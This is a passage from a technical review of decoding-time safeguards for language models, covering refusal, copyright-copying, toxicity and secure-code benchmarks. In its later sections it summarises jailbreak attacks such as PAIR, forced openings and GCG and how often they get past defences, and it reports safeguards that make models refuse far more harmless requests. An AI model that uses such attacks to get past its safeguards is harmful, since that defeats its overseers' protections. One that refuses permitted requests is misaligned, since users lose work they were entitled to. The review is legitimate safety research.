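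Across five main models, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard HarmBench questions. On WildJailbreak, whose attacks run over several sentences, it rose by only 1.5 points to 21.0%, and the finance model's refusal rate fell by 9.5 points. Perhaps the small chat model also fails to refuse these attacks, in which case keeping the output close to it would not add refusals. Chawla and colleagues counted refusals by looking for standard phrases, which misses harmless replies that are worded differently.

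Llama-3.1-8B also refused more harmless requests, with refusals rising from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest and from 11.0% to 22.3% on a harder set. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points, but those tests used a lighter setting with one candidate answer. The medical model also scored just 13.1% before the change, so it had little accuracy to lose. Generation took about twice as long with one candidate and five times as long with three.

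### Transfer through the safe model

An operator can apply these decoders to a new constraint by replacing the safe model, without changing the algorithm. He et al. suggest using their decoder to protect privacy, prevent insecure code and enforce company policy, but they haven't tested any of these uses. The operator first needs a model that respects the new constraint, which may be much harder to obtain than a list or a set of examples. The right budget may also change. Vyas et al. note that a few bits of leaked information are unlikely to infringe copyright but can reveal a medical diagnosis, however the model words it.

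This family also has the best theoretical case for spillover protection. A divergence limit applies to the whole distribution, so one safe model can protect against several kinds of violation at once, including some that nobody thought to list, but only for constraints that the safe model satisfies. A model trained on openly licensed text may have learned slurs from old novels and public forums. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still recite a copyrighted chapter, and keeping another model close to it would not prevent that. Tests by He and colleagues measured copying but not toxicity, while those of SafeDecoding, SafeInfer and AlignBeam concentrated on harmful requests and didn't measure copying.

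## Toxicity and copyright under wider measurement

Even within a single constraint, a good test result may not generalise, because researchers can't measure copying or toxicity directly. They use proxies, such as the longest run of shared words or a classifier's score, and a safeguard that does well on one proxy may do badly on another. Several groups have retested copyright and toxicity safeguards with a wider set of measures, and some earlier successes now look much narrower.

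### One answer and two verdicts

Suppose a novel contains this passage:

> Marta Quill was twelve when she found the letter, folded in a dead sailor's coat. She learned from it that her father had wrecked the ship for its cargo. She kept silent all winter. On the night he sailed home through a storm, she put out the lighthouse lamp, and in the morning she blamed the oil.

A user asks a model for an original story about the sea, and the model writes:

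> Ines lived at the harbour light with her uncle. One day a drowned man washed up among the rocks with a note inside his jacket. She read that her uncle had lured a ship aground to rob it. Ines told nobody. Months later, when his own boat was late and the waves were high, she let the light go dark. Afterwards, she said the wick had failed.

The two texts share no two consecutive words, so the story passes any test of exact overlap, and MemFree, the mask on copied sequences, would never activate. The story fails a test of plot similarity because in both texts a girl finds a dead sailor's coat, reads a message hidden in it, learns that her guardian wrecked a ship for its goods, keeps quiet, puts out the light while he is at sea in bad weather, and blames the equipment.

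Whether the safeguard has failed depends on the operator's rule. An output that retells a protected story without reproducing its text breaks a rule against retelling protected stories, but not one against reproducing protected text. The metric can also be wrong. It misses a failure of the safeguard if it passes an output that readers agree breaks the rule, and if it flags an output that readers consider acceptable, the safeguard may be working properly.

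### CoTaEval's eight measures of copying

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoTaEval, a benchmark for operators who have to stop a trained model from reproducing particular works. Operators cannot always remove those works before training. A company may license Reddit posts, for instance, without knowing that some contain another person's text.

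The benchmark uses CNN news articles and book chapters. The model receives the opening of a blocked text, and software compares its continuation with the real one. Wei and colleagues ranked the texts by perplexity to find ones that the model would readily reproduce, so copying should be more common in these tests than in ordinary use. They used eight measures:

| What it detects | Measures |
|---|---|
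| Exact copies | Longest shared run in characters; longest shared run in words |
| Near-copies | Shared words (ROUGE-1); shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L); total length of all shared runs of more than three words; number of single-character edits separating the texts; overlap between their sets of short sequences |
| Similar meaning | Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings |

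By comparison, the copying result for LLMSafeGuard rested on a single overlap score.

A good method also has to leave the model useful. Wei and colleagues asked the model about facts in the blocked articles, since copyright doesn't protect facts, and about other articles it was free to reproduce. They scored answers with F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. For books, they compared the model's summaries with reference summaries. They also ran MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and measured speed.

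The win rate combines the eight measures into the probability that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random example and measure. It depends on which methods are compared. MemFree scored 45.7% in one test, and 63.0% on the same model and kind of text when compared only with the unprotected model and versions of MemFree with longer sequences. The win rate also counts a win by one character the same as a win by 100 words. It can therefore rank methods within a test, but it doesn't show how much copying remains.

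### Text retrieved into the prompt

A model can copy a text because it memorised it in training or because a search tool has just placed it in the prompt. To test the second case, called retrieval-augmented generation, Wei and colleagues gave Llama 2 chat models the whole blocked text along with its opening. They tested three methods: MemFree with sequences of length six, a system prompt with a copyright instruction taken from Bing Chat, and random noise added to the logits of the 50 most probable tokens. The table gives win rates on news and books, then F1 for facts from the blocked news articles, all in percent. The first figure in each cell is for the 7B model and the second for the 70B model.

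| Method | News | Books | Facts from blocked news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4, 15.9 | 23.8, 18.2 | 53.9, 59.5 |
| Instruction | 59.1, 28.4 | 43.5, 26.3 | 54.3, 59.4 |
| Noise | 46.8, 68.9 | 57.4, 73.0 | 19.1, 12.0 |
| MemFree | 45.7, 62.8 | 51.2, 60.9 | 47.3, 51.4 |

The instruction was the best method for the small model on news, but it ranked below both noise and MemFree for the large one. In individual answers, it often either prevented copying entirely or had no effect. In one example the model refused to continue the article, and in another it reproduced the same 154 consecutive words as it did without the instruction. Wei and colleagues point to research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that doesn't refuse immediately tends to keep copying.

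Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 logits reduced copying but also greatly reduced accuracy. On the small model, MMLU fell from 48.2 to 35.4. If a model gives one word a probability of 98% and the only alternative 2%, noise of that size reverses their order about one time in six. These reversals interrupt correct answers as often as copied passages.

MemFree preserved most of the facts, but it often replaced an exact copy with a damaged one. In a report on tropical storms, the model using MemFree left out spaces, misspelled common words and changed the "2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to the "200" season. Any reader would still recognise the article, so the safeguard failed, although a measure of exact copying would count the output as a success.

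A second example, an article on deaths in childbirth in Peru, is harder to judge. MemFree reduced the longest shared run from 139 words to 4, but the similarity in meaning fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. Wei and colleagues warn that the new text may still be risky if courts give weight to similar meaning. But their own example of a desirable answer, a summary that repeats the facts of a blocked passage, should also be similar in meaning to its source. A high similarity score therefore can't distinguish copied expression from permitted facts, and a safeguard that reduced it to zero would probably stop the model from discussing the subject.

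### Memorised text and reversed context-aware decoding

For text learned in training, Wei and colleagues also tested reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD. It builds on an earlier technique that makes a model rely more on a document in its prompt, and does the opposite. The decoder searches a store of blocked texts for a passage c that resembles the prompt. If it finds one that is close enough, it runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with c in the prompt, and combines the logits:

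new logit = (1 + α) · (normal logit) − α · (logit with c in the prompt)

The formula lowers the logit of a word that becomes more likely when the blocked passage is in the prompt, because that word is probably part of the passage. Suppose the copied word has a normal logit of 3 and the only alternative has 1, which gives the copied word a probability of 0.88. With the passage in the prompt, the logits are 5 and 1. At α = 3, the setting used in the main results, the copied word's new logit is 4 × 3 − 3 × 5 = −3, while the alternative's stays at 1. The probability of copying falls to about 0.02.

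Wei and colleagues apply R-CAD only to memorised text, perhaps because it has no effect on a passage that a search tool has already put in the prompt. Both runs of the model then include the passage and give logits of 5 and 1. The copied word's new logit is 4 × 5 − 3 × 5 = 5, so its probability stays at 0.98. For the same reason, R-CAD would have little effect on a passage the model has memorised so well that adding it to the prompt barely changes the logits.

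The table shows the results for memorised news. The last four rows are unlearning methods, which retrain the model to forget the blocked articles and are included for comparison. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict those articles badly. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on articles the model may keep, while KL minimisation adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on those permitted articles. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer questions about the blocked articles with "I don't know".

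| Method | Win rate (%) | Facts, blocked articles | Facts, other articles | MMLU | MT-Bench | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
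| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

R-CAD's scores for facts are misleading because the questions weren't similar enough to the stored articles to trigger the search, so the model answered them without any intervention. Slower decoding therefore appears to be the method's only drawback. When Wei and colleagues made the decoder retrieve the right article for every question, F1 on the blocked articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7, or to 14.9 with a weaker setting (α = 1). The drop in ordinary use depends on how often ordinary questions would trigger the search, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

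Unlearning methods had three of the four highest win rates but did more damage than anything except noise. Finding suitable settings also took about 30 hours of GPU time per unlearning method, which is not included in the speed column. MemFree's win rate was barely above the unprotected model's. None of the methods reliably prevented high similarity in meaning.

These results come from simulated memorisation. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on the news articles for three passes, which lowered its MMLU score from 48.2 to 35.3 before they applied any safeguard. They left books out of this part because summarising a chapter requires including it in the prompt, and any copying might then come from there. Fine-tuning can produce far more uniform copying than ordinary training. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with almost no exact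 copying beforehand retrieved the passages used in fine-tuning almost perfectly afterwards, in both English and Dutch. Memorisation is patchy without fine-tuning, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives rates that vary widely between books and between models. A method that works on freshly memorised articles may therefore behave differently on a novel that the model has only partly memorised.

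### Copied events and characters

The measures in CoTaEval compare wording and general meaning, but none checks for a borrowed plot. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) added such a test in *CopyBench* because of how courts have interpreted copyright. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), an American court held that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Later cases have treated a story's plot and characters as part of what the law protects.

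Their test of copied text gives a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compares its continuation with the next 50 words. An answer counts as a copy if ROUGE-L exceeds 0.8. The test of copied stories covers 118 novels and works differently:

1. GPT-4 extracts about 20 important events from a study guide's summary of a novel, and the researchers list the names of its characters.
2. The model under test receives a story opening based on one of the events and has to write an original story.
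3. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, checks which of the novel's events occur in the new story. The story counts as copying events if it contains more than five.
4. A program looks for the characters' names, ignoring any that were in the prompt. The story counts as copying characters if it has more than three.

The story about Ines would be just over the limit for events if all six shared events were on the list. It would pass the test for characters because no names match.

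Chen and colleagues tried MemFree and an instruction not to copy existing works. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as copying.

| Model | Safeguard | Text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | None | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| | Instruction | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| | MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama2-70B | None | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| | Instruction | 2.6 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
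| | MemFree | 0.3 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama2-70B-Tulu | None | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| | Instruction | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| | MemFree | 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

MemFree removed around nine-tenths of the copied text but had no clear effect on copied events or characters. For Llama3-70B, copied events rose from 6.9% to 7.2%, a difference of about five stories out of 1,770. The algorithm worked as designed, but the stories contained no sequences from the filter for it to mask.

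In unprotected models, the rate of copied text is also a poor guide to other kinds of copying. Llama3-8B copied text in 0.2% of answers but characters in 4.5%. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, copied text fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, while copied events rose from 1.5% to 3.4% and copied characters from 1.4% to 4.5%. In some cases, retraining reduced copying more than decoding-time methods did. The instruction-tuned Llama3-70B had rates of 0.2% for text, 1.2% for events and 4.2% for characters, although its score for recalling facts from the books fell from 40.0 to 30.2. With Mixtral, instruction tuning almost eliminated copied text but raised copied events from 1.3% to 2.0%.

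People who checked a sample from the event test agreed with only 68% of the events that Flan-T5-XL had detected, and the model had missed 13% of the events they found, so the test will misclassify some stories near the limit. The name-matching program was much more accurate, although it accepts a first name alone, so an unrelated character called Tom can count as a match. These errors make the absolute rates uncertain, but they probably don't explain why MemFree works on one test and not on the others, since the same graders were used for stories with and without it.

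Later methods have begun to address copying beyond exact text. In a small test of copied characters, He and colleagues found that Anchored Decoding gave the best trade-off between copying and fluency. They had to switch off its adjustment for familiar prompts, which could reduce fluency in this task. They suggest that non-literal copying may need a method tailored to the domain. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) targets paraphrases with a form of activation steering. It uses a sparse autoencoder to identify features linked to copyrighted material and limits them during generation. The paper reports less infringement on standard benchmarks with no loss of general ability. *CopyShield* (2026), a newer benchmark of copyright defences, cites both CoTaEval and CopyBench.

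### Toxicity scores and human judgement

The main evidence that automatic toxicity scores differ from readers' judgments dates from 2021. The language models in these studies are old and small, but Perspective API and classifiers trained on online comments remained standard tools for years afterwards. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on RealToxicityPrompts. Their output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low score from a toxicity classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. They also tested PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal states during generation, and retrained the model on data without toxic documents.

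The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM and output filter | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| PPLM, output filter and strictest data filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |

People then rated 300 continuations from each setting. On average, they found less toxicity as the automatic scores fell, so the safeguards worked. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

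Some of this follows from arithmetic, since most flags are false alarms when violations are rare. If a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones, cutting the toxic share of outputs from 20% to 0.5% lowers the share of correct flags from about 96% to 31%. Further reductions in the score may then come mostly from removing wrongly flagged harmless text. Small improvements from a low starting point, such as those in Coroi's test of personalised decoding, should therefore be treated with caution.

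The classifier's mistakes also followed patterns. With the strictest data filter and no decoding-time method, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Other errors arose because the test cut each continuation after 20 tokens, which could leave a fragment of a harmless word that looked like an obscenity. People and the classifier tended to agree more on longer texts.

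Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The raters' agreement was 0.49, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Welbl and colleagues mention sarcasm and political discontent as cases where people differ, and warn that judgements depend on culture and context.

### Text by and about minority groups

A classifier that mistakes a group's language for abuse distorts both the measurement of a safeguard and the safeguard itself. A test by Welbl and colleagues shows the effect on measurement most clearly. They used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and others in what researchers call White-aligned English. By Perspective API's scores, the unprotected model had a 0.72 probability of producing toxic text at least once after African-American English prompts and 0.59 after White-aligned ones. Human raters found almost no difference, with average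 toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. An operator relying on the automatic score would conclude that the model was more abusive after African-American English prompts, and might strengthen the safeguard there unnecessarily.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, an output filter and fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and tested it on tweets that Perspective API had classified as non-toxic. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without guidance, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the highest GeDi guidance strengths, it was about 400 times as high.

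Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, because perplexity on existing tweets doesn't show what a model would write. All the methods reduced toxicity, but quality was lower after prompts in African-American English than after the others. The largest difference was in staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for this only half as often after African-American English prompts as after the others.

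Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods used. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many genuinely toxic comments attack minority groups, so those groups' names appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. A scorer can learn to treat both the dialect and the names as signs of abuse, and strengthening the constraint then steers the model further away from them. Unlike the false positives in Perspective API, this is a failure of the safeguard itself, so a better grader would detect it but not fix it.

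Common measures of quality can miss this failure too. Welbl and colleagues show that a filter on finished outputs hardly changes a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, however biased the filter is. If the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the number of tokens in the text. The filter multiplies the text's probability by ε or more, and rescaling can only raise it again, so the loss for the whole text grows by at most −ln(ε), spread over n tokens. Suppose a filter discards 99 out of 100 texts that mention women. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss then rises by no more than 0.046 per token and perplexity by less than 5%. An evaluation based on perplexity would find almost nothing wrong with a system that had nearly stopped writing about women.

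### Implicit toxicity and other languages

Most toxicity tests concern open abuse in English. Perspective API defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. The remark "she's surprisingly well spoken for someone from that estate" arguably fits this definition, but it contains no word that a list could block. A scorer can lower the remark's probability during decoding only if the people who labelled its training comments recognised such remarks as insults. If the classifier that grades the output was trained on similar comments, it may also miss the remark, and the test will then count the output as non-toxic.

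Some harms appear only across many texts. If every surgeon in a model's stories is a man and every nurse is a woman, no single story is toxic, so a decoder or grader that scores one answer at a time cannot detect the pattern. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes such stereotypes and biases. Their results, and those of Xu and colleagues, therefore provide no evidence that decoding-time methods reduce this kind of implicit toxicity.

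The evidence for other languages is also indirect. In 2021, Perspective API had production-level classifiers for six languages besides English, and Welbl and colleagues warned against applying their findings outside English. The weaker results in the 2026 survey of multilingual detoxification aren't specific to decoding-time methods. If the classifier used to steer decoding is weak in a language, it can give abusive and harmless words similar scores, so reweighting changes little. If the classifier used to evaluate the output is also weak, it can miss the abuse that gets through. Low automatic toxicity scores could then mean either that the safeguard works or that both classifiers fail to detect abuse. Ratings by native speakers would distinguish these possibilities.

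### The case for narrow metrics

Narrow metrics are still useful. Two researchers who count the longest run of shared words in the same outputs will get the same number, even years apart. Plot similarity scores depend on which language model extracts the events and which one searches for them, and toxicity ratings depend on the raters. Researchers can also run a narrow metric on every output, whereas Welbl and colleagues had only 300 human-rated samples per setting.

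Sometimes the narrow metric matches the actual requirement. String comparison is the right way to test GitHub Copilot's optional filter, for example, because the filter hides suggestions that match or nearly match public code on GitHub. American law also gives some support to measuring wording. Chen and colleagues note that extensive verbatim copying is more likely to infringe than looser similarity. They also note that facts and ideas are generally free to use, so a broad similarity score would penalise a lawful summary.

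Adding measures doesn't always add information. Chen and colleagues tried a semantic similarity measure for copied passages, but it correlated highly with ROUGE-L, so they reported only ROUGE-L. The test for copied stories gave a different result because both the task and the measure were different.

A narrow measure can mislead when researchers report it under a broad name. With MemFree, Llama3-70B closely reproduced the next 50 words of a novel in 0.6% of tests, a precise claim that others can check. But in the same experiment, 15.5% of the model's stories contained copied characters, so calling 0.6% its rate of copyright violations would be wrong.

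## What wider task suites change

Better measures of toxicity and copying still cover only two constraints. Other benchmarks test more kinds of constraint, and also add program code, narrow categories of harm, and harmless requests that look dangerous. On these benchmarks, several safeguards that performed best in earlier tests no longer do, and a one-line instruction sometimes outperforms them.

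### Decoders against a plain instruction

Researchers developed FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2, which can't reliably follow an instruction to be polite. Most chat models can, so a decoding method now has to work better than putting the request in the prompt. Ashok and Póczos tested whether such methods do, using part of ConGenBench, their 2024 collection of 17 task datasets and 18 labelled datasets for training scorers.

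They compared four decoders (FUDGE, DExperts, its variant Air-Decoding, and NeuroLogic A*esque) with five baselines. The baselines were the unguided model, reranking (which picks the highest-scoring of several finished texts), a bare instruction, an instruction with two worked examples, and Ashok's own writing as a human standard. The bare instruction for toxicity was "Continue the text Make the output nontoxic". Three paid raters scored each output from 1 to 10 on how well it met the constraint, and most tasks had 50 outputs per method. The table gives average scores with Mistral Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

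| Task | Unguided | Bare instruction | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxicity | Not reported | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive sentiment | Not reported | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| World news topic | 6.79 | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalism | 7.08 | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Excitement | 6.76 | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |
| Irony | 6.92 | 7.65 | Too slow | Too slow | 7.91 |

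The instruction beat both decoders in every comparison that included all three. On toxicity, it led NeuroLogic by 0.38, less than the average standard deviation of 0.43 that Ashok and Póczos report. The lead is still clear if 0.43 is the spread between individual outputs, because the average of 50 outputs would then have a standard error of only about 0.06. If it is the spread between raters' averages, the two methods may be equally good.

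The consistency of the results is better evidence. Ashok and Póczos also ran the toxicity and sentiment tests with Falcon and MPT models. In all nine combinations of model and task that included decoders, the better of the two instructions beat the best decoder, although by only 0.02 on sensationalism. With Falcon and MPT, the decoders ran only on versions without instruction training, so those comparisons differ in both method and training.

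The decoders may also have had poor settings. Ashok chose the settings by scoring five sample outputs for each on the sentiment task, then used them for every task. The scorers were trained on synthetic labels. On sensationalism, NeuroLogic did worse than the unguided model. For the ironic stories, FUDGE took 14 hours to generate five examples, and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours.

An operator can use an instruction and a decoder together. Huang and colleagues did this, and their decoder raised keyword coverage above what the instruction achieved alone. A decoder that can't improve on the instruction slows generation without any benefit.

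ConGenBench's count of 17 datasets also overstates its variety, because the datasets supply prompts rather than constraints. Of the six tasks in the table, only toxicity requires the model to avoid certain content, while the other five require it to add a quality.

### Word limits and sentence limits

Ashok and Póczos also tested 13 structural constraints, which restrict a text's form rather than its content: five on the number of words, five on the number of sentences and three on parts of speech. A program checked whether each output met its constraint. The table shows the percentage that did, as a range across five sets of prompts.

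| Constraint | Reranking | Bare instruction | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 0–2 | 50–72 | 5–21 |
| Exactly 10 words | 0 | 8–15 | 5–29 |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 2–12 | 88–100 | 12–75 |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 10–82 | 80–98 | 76–100 |
| 2 or 3 sentences | 60–100 | 78–98 | 100 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, NeuroLogic produced exactly two sentences more often than the instruction did (100% against 92%), but it kept to one to five words far less often (5% against 72%).

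The likely reason is that NeuroLogic can only choose among continuations the model would write anyway. Mistral often stops after two or three sentences, as the reranking column shows, so some continuations pass and others fail. It almost never stops within five words, so nearly every continuation fails and the decoder can't use the scores to choose between them. An instruction makes short answers more probable from the start, as it did in DeAL's ten-word test.

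On part-of-speech constraints, none of the three methods ever produced exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, yet all three avoided pronouns in at least 94% of outputs. A counting program that usually failed to recognise nouns, verbs and pronouns would give the same odd pattern.

Results on structural constraints are a poor guide to how well content bans work. A program can enforce a maximum word count exactly by forcing the text to stop, even in mid-sentence, but no program enforces a ban on insults exactly. A model's trouble with counting words also doesn't make it any worse at avoiding insults. An average over all 19 tasks would hide both facts.

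### Instructions on newer models

The models in ConGenBench date from 2023. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, include an instruction among their baselines on newer open models. Their own decoder, Neuron Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), pairs the main model with a small expert trained for safety and limits how often the expert intervenes:

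1. Before writing, the main model rates the risk of the request. A high rating sets the expert's weight to 0.9 and a low one to 0.1.
2. At each token, the software measures the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities.
3. It adds this distance to a running total that slowly decays.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the software mixes the two sets of probabilities for that token and resets the total. Otherwise the main model writes alone.

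The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. In the forced-opening attack, the attacker supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. The baselines include SafeDecoding, which also mixes in an expert model, and Self-Reminder, which wraps the request in reminders to answer safely.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B: PAIR | Vicuna-7B: forced opening | Llama 3.1-8B: PAIR | Llama 3.1-8B: forced opening | Qwen3-8B: PAIR | Qwen3-8B: forced opening |
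|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 66.7 | 10 | 50.0 | 26 | 2.7 |
| Self-Reminder | 36 | 15.8 | 6 | 4.2 | 14 | 0.6 |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 65.8 | 8 | 52.4 | 16 | 11.8 |
| NGSD | 6 | 4.9 | 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 0.9 |

The reminder did better than SafeDecoding in five of the six columns. Some of these differences are tiny. The PAIR figures appear to rest on 50 requests each, so 14% and 16% differ by one answer. The gaps are much larger for forced openings, and on Qwen3 SafeDecoding made that attack more successful than it was with no defence. NGSD did better than the reminder in five columns, so a decoder can still help.

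Shen and colleagues also replaced SafeDecoding's expert with their own small one. The success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens, then rose from 0% to 92% on Vicuna. SafeDecoding's good early results therefore depended heavily on its original expert.

Instructions are a weak baseline for models without instruction training. Chawla and colleagues found that a safety prompt lowered the refusal rate of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 16.9% to 14.3%.

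### Code that is both secure and correct

Code generation is a different kind of task, and software can test whether the output is both safe and useful. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming tasks in C, C++ and Python that cover 34 known types of security weakness. Two analysis programs check each answer for weaknesses, and a unit test checks that the code works.

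For each task, Fu and colleagues listed phrases that the code must contain or avoid. For example, a program that reads an item from an array must first check that the position is inside the array. The list stands in for "write secure code", a meaning-based rule that no program can enforce directly.

They tried two decoders. Constrained beam sampling works from left to right:

1. It extends each partial program by sampling, and masks tokens that might lead to a banned phrase.
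2. It also makes copies that it forces to continue with the next token of a required phrase.
3. It groups the results by how much of the required phrases they contain, then keeps the most probable ones from each group.

Without the grouping, the forced copies would often lose to more natural continuations before the required phrase was complete.

The other decoder, MuCoLa, starts with a complete draft and adjusts all its tokens together, following gradients towards text that is more probable and better meets the constraints. This avoids evaluating unfinished programs, in which a missing check could still come later.

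The main baseline was SVEN, a version of the CodeGen model with a small set of trained vectors placed before the prompt. Its training data covered nine types of security weakness. Earlier work had measured SVEN by its security rate, the share of secure programs among the distinct ones that compile. This rate can mislead because it counts duplicates only once. A model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once scores 50%, although only one answer in ten is secure. The rate also counts a program that consists only of comments as secure.

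Fu and colleagues instead estimate the chance that at least one of k answers is both secure and correct. If s of n sampled programs pass both tests, the estimate for a task is

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a single answer this is simply s/n. The table gives percentages, with single-answer figures in the last two columns.

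| Model | Decoding | Security rate | Correct | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | Top-p sampling | 53.7 | 49.9 | 26.1 |
| SVEN | Top-p sampling | 71.9 | 43.0 | 29.1 |
| CodeGen | Beam sampling | 54.1 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| CodeGen | Constrained beam sampling | 79.1 | 61.1 | 51.3 |
| StarCoder2 | Beam sampling | 55.8 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| StarCoder2 | Constrained beam sampling | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.6 |
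| StarCoder2 | MuCoLa | 80.2 | 46.1 | 39.6 |

With top-p sampling, SVEN scores 18 points higher than CodeGen on security alone, but only 3 points higher when the code must also work. On that combined measure, CodeGen with beam sampling and no security measures scores higher than SVEN with top-p sampling. In one task, greeting a user by name on a web page, SVEN's security rate was 100% against CodeGen's 22.8%, but only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, against 18% of CodeGen's.

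MuCoLa drops from first to last among the StarCoder2 rows. Fu and colleagues found that it struggled with long required phrases and confused punctuation such as "[" and "(". It also had trouble putting required text in the right position. A check for a missing value is useless after the line that uses the value, whereas the word "book" can go almost anywhere in a sentence about a book.

In these tests, constrained beam sampling had two advantages over GPT-4, which scored 47.5% for secure and correct code. The people who wrote each task's constraints knew which weakness the task was meant to provoke, and the software could generate up to 100 programs per task to find ten that met the constraints. The results show that a decoder can enforce a known remedy, but not that it would protect a programmer who hasn't thought of the weakness.

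Fu and colleagues also split the tasks by whether SVEN's training data covered the weakness. With beam sampling, SVEN's combined score was 51.1% on the 33 covered tasks and 27.9% on the other 58. They take this as a failure to generalise, but the other tasks may be harder. Constrained CodeGen, which had no such training, scored 44.3% on those 58 tasks. Given its overall average of 51.3%, it must have scored about 64% on the covered ones, so the gap between its two scores was almost as large as SVEN's. Scores for unguided CodeGen on the same split would show whether SVEN's training helped with weaknesses it didn't cover.

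A badly chosen phrase can also exclude correct programs, the kind of mismatch that *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* examined in 2026.

### Averages over categories of harm

SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests across more than 40 narrow categories. Chawla and colleagues ran 440 of its requests through AlignBeam, their decoder that takes refusals from a small chat model. The table compares the refusal rate on these requests with the rate on AdvBench, which lacks such narrow categories.

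| Main model | SORRY-Bench, before | SORRY-Bench, after | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 18.0 | 63.2 | 91.7 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 55.2 | 65.7 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 13.2 | 45.0 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 61.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 63.4 | 95.8 |

Every model refused a far smaller share of the requests in SORRY-Bench. These totals combine all the categories, so they don't show which categories the failures fall in. With about ten requests in each category, a model that refused everything except one category would still score about 98%.

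Results for a single category can differ greatly from the average. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests of SafeInfer on Mistral, the rate of harmful answers averaged 29% across 11 categories but reached 48% for malware, so the average would have understated the risk for an operator worried mainly about malware.

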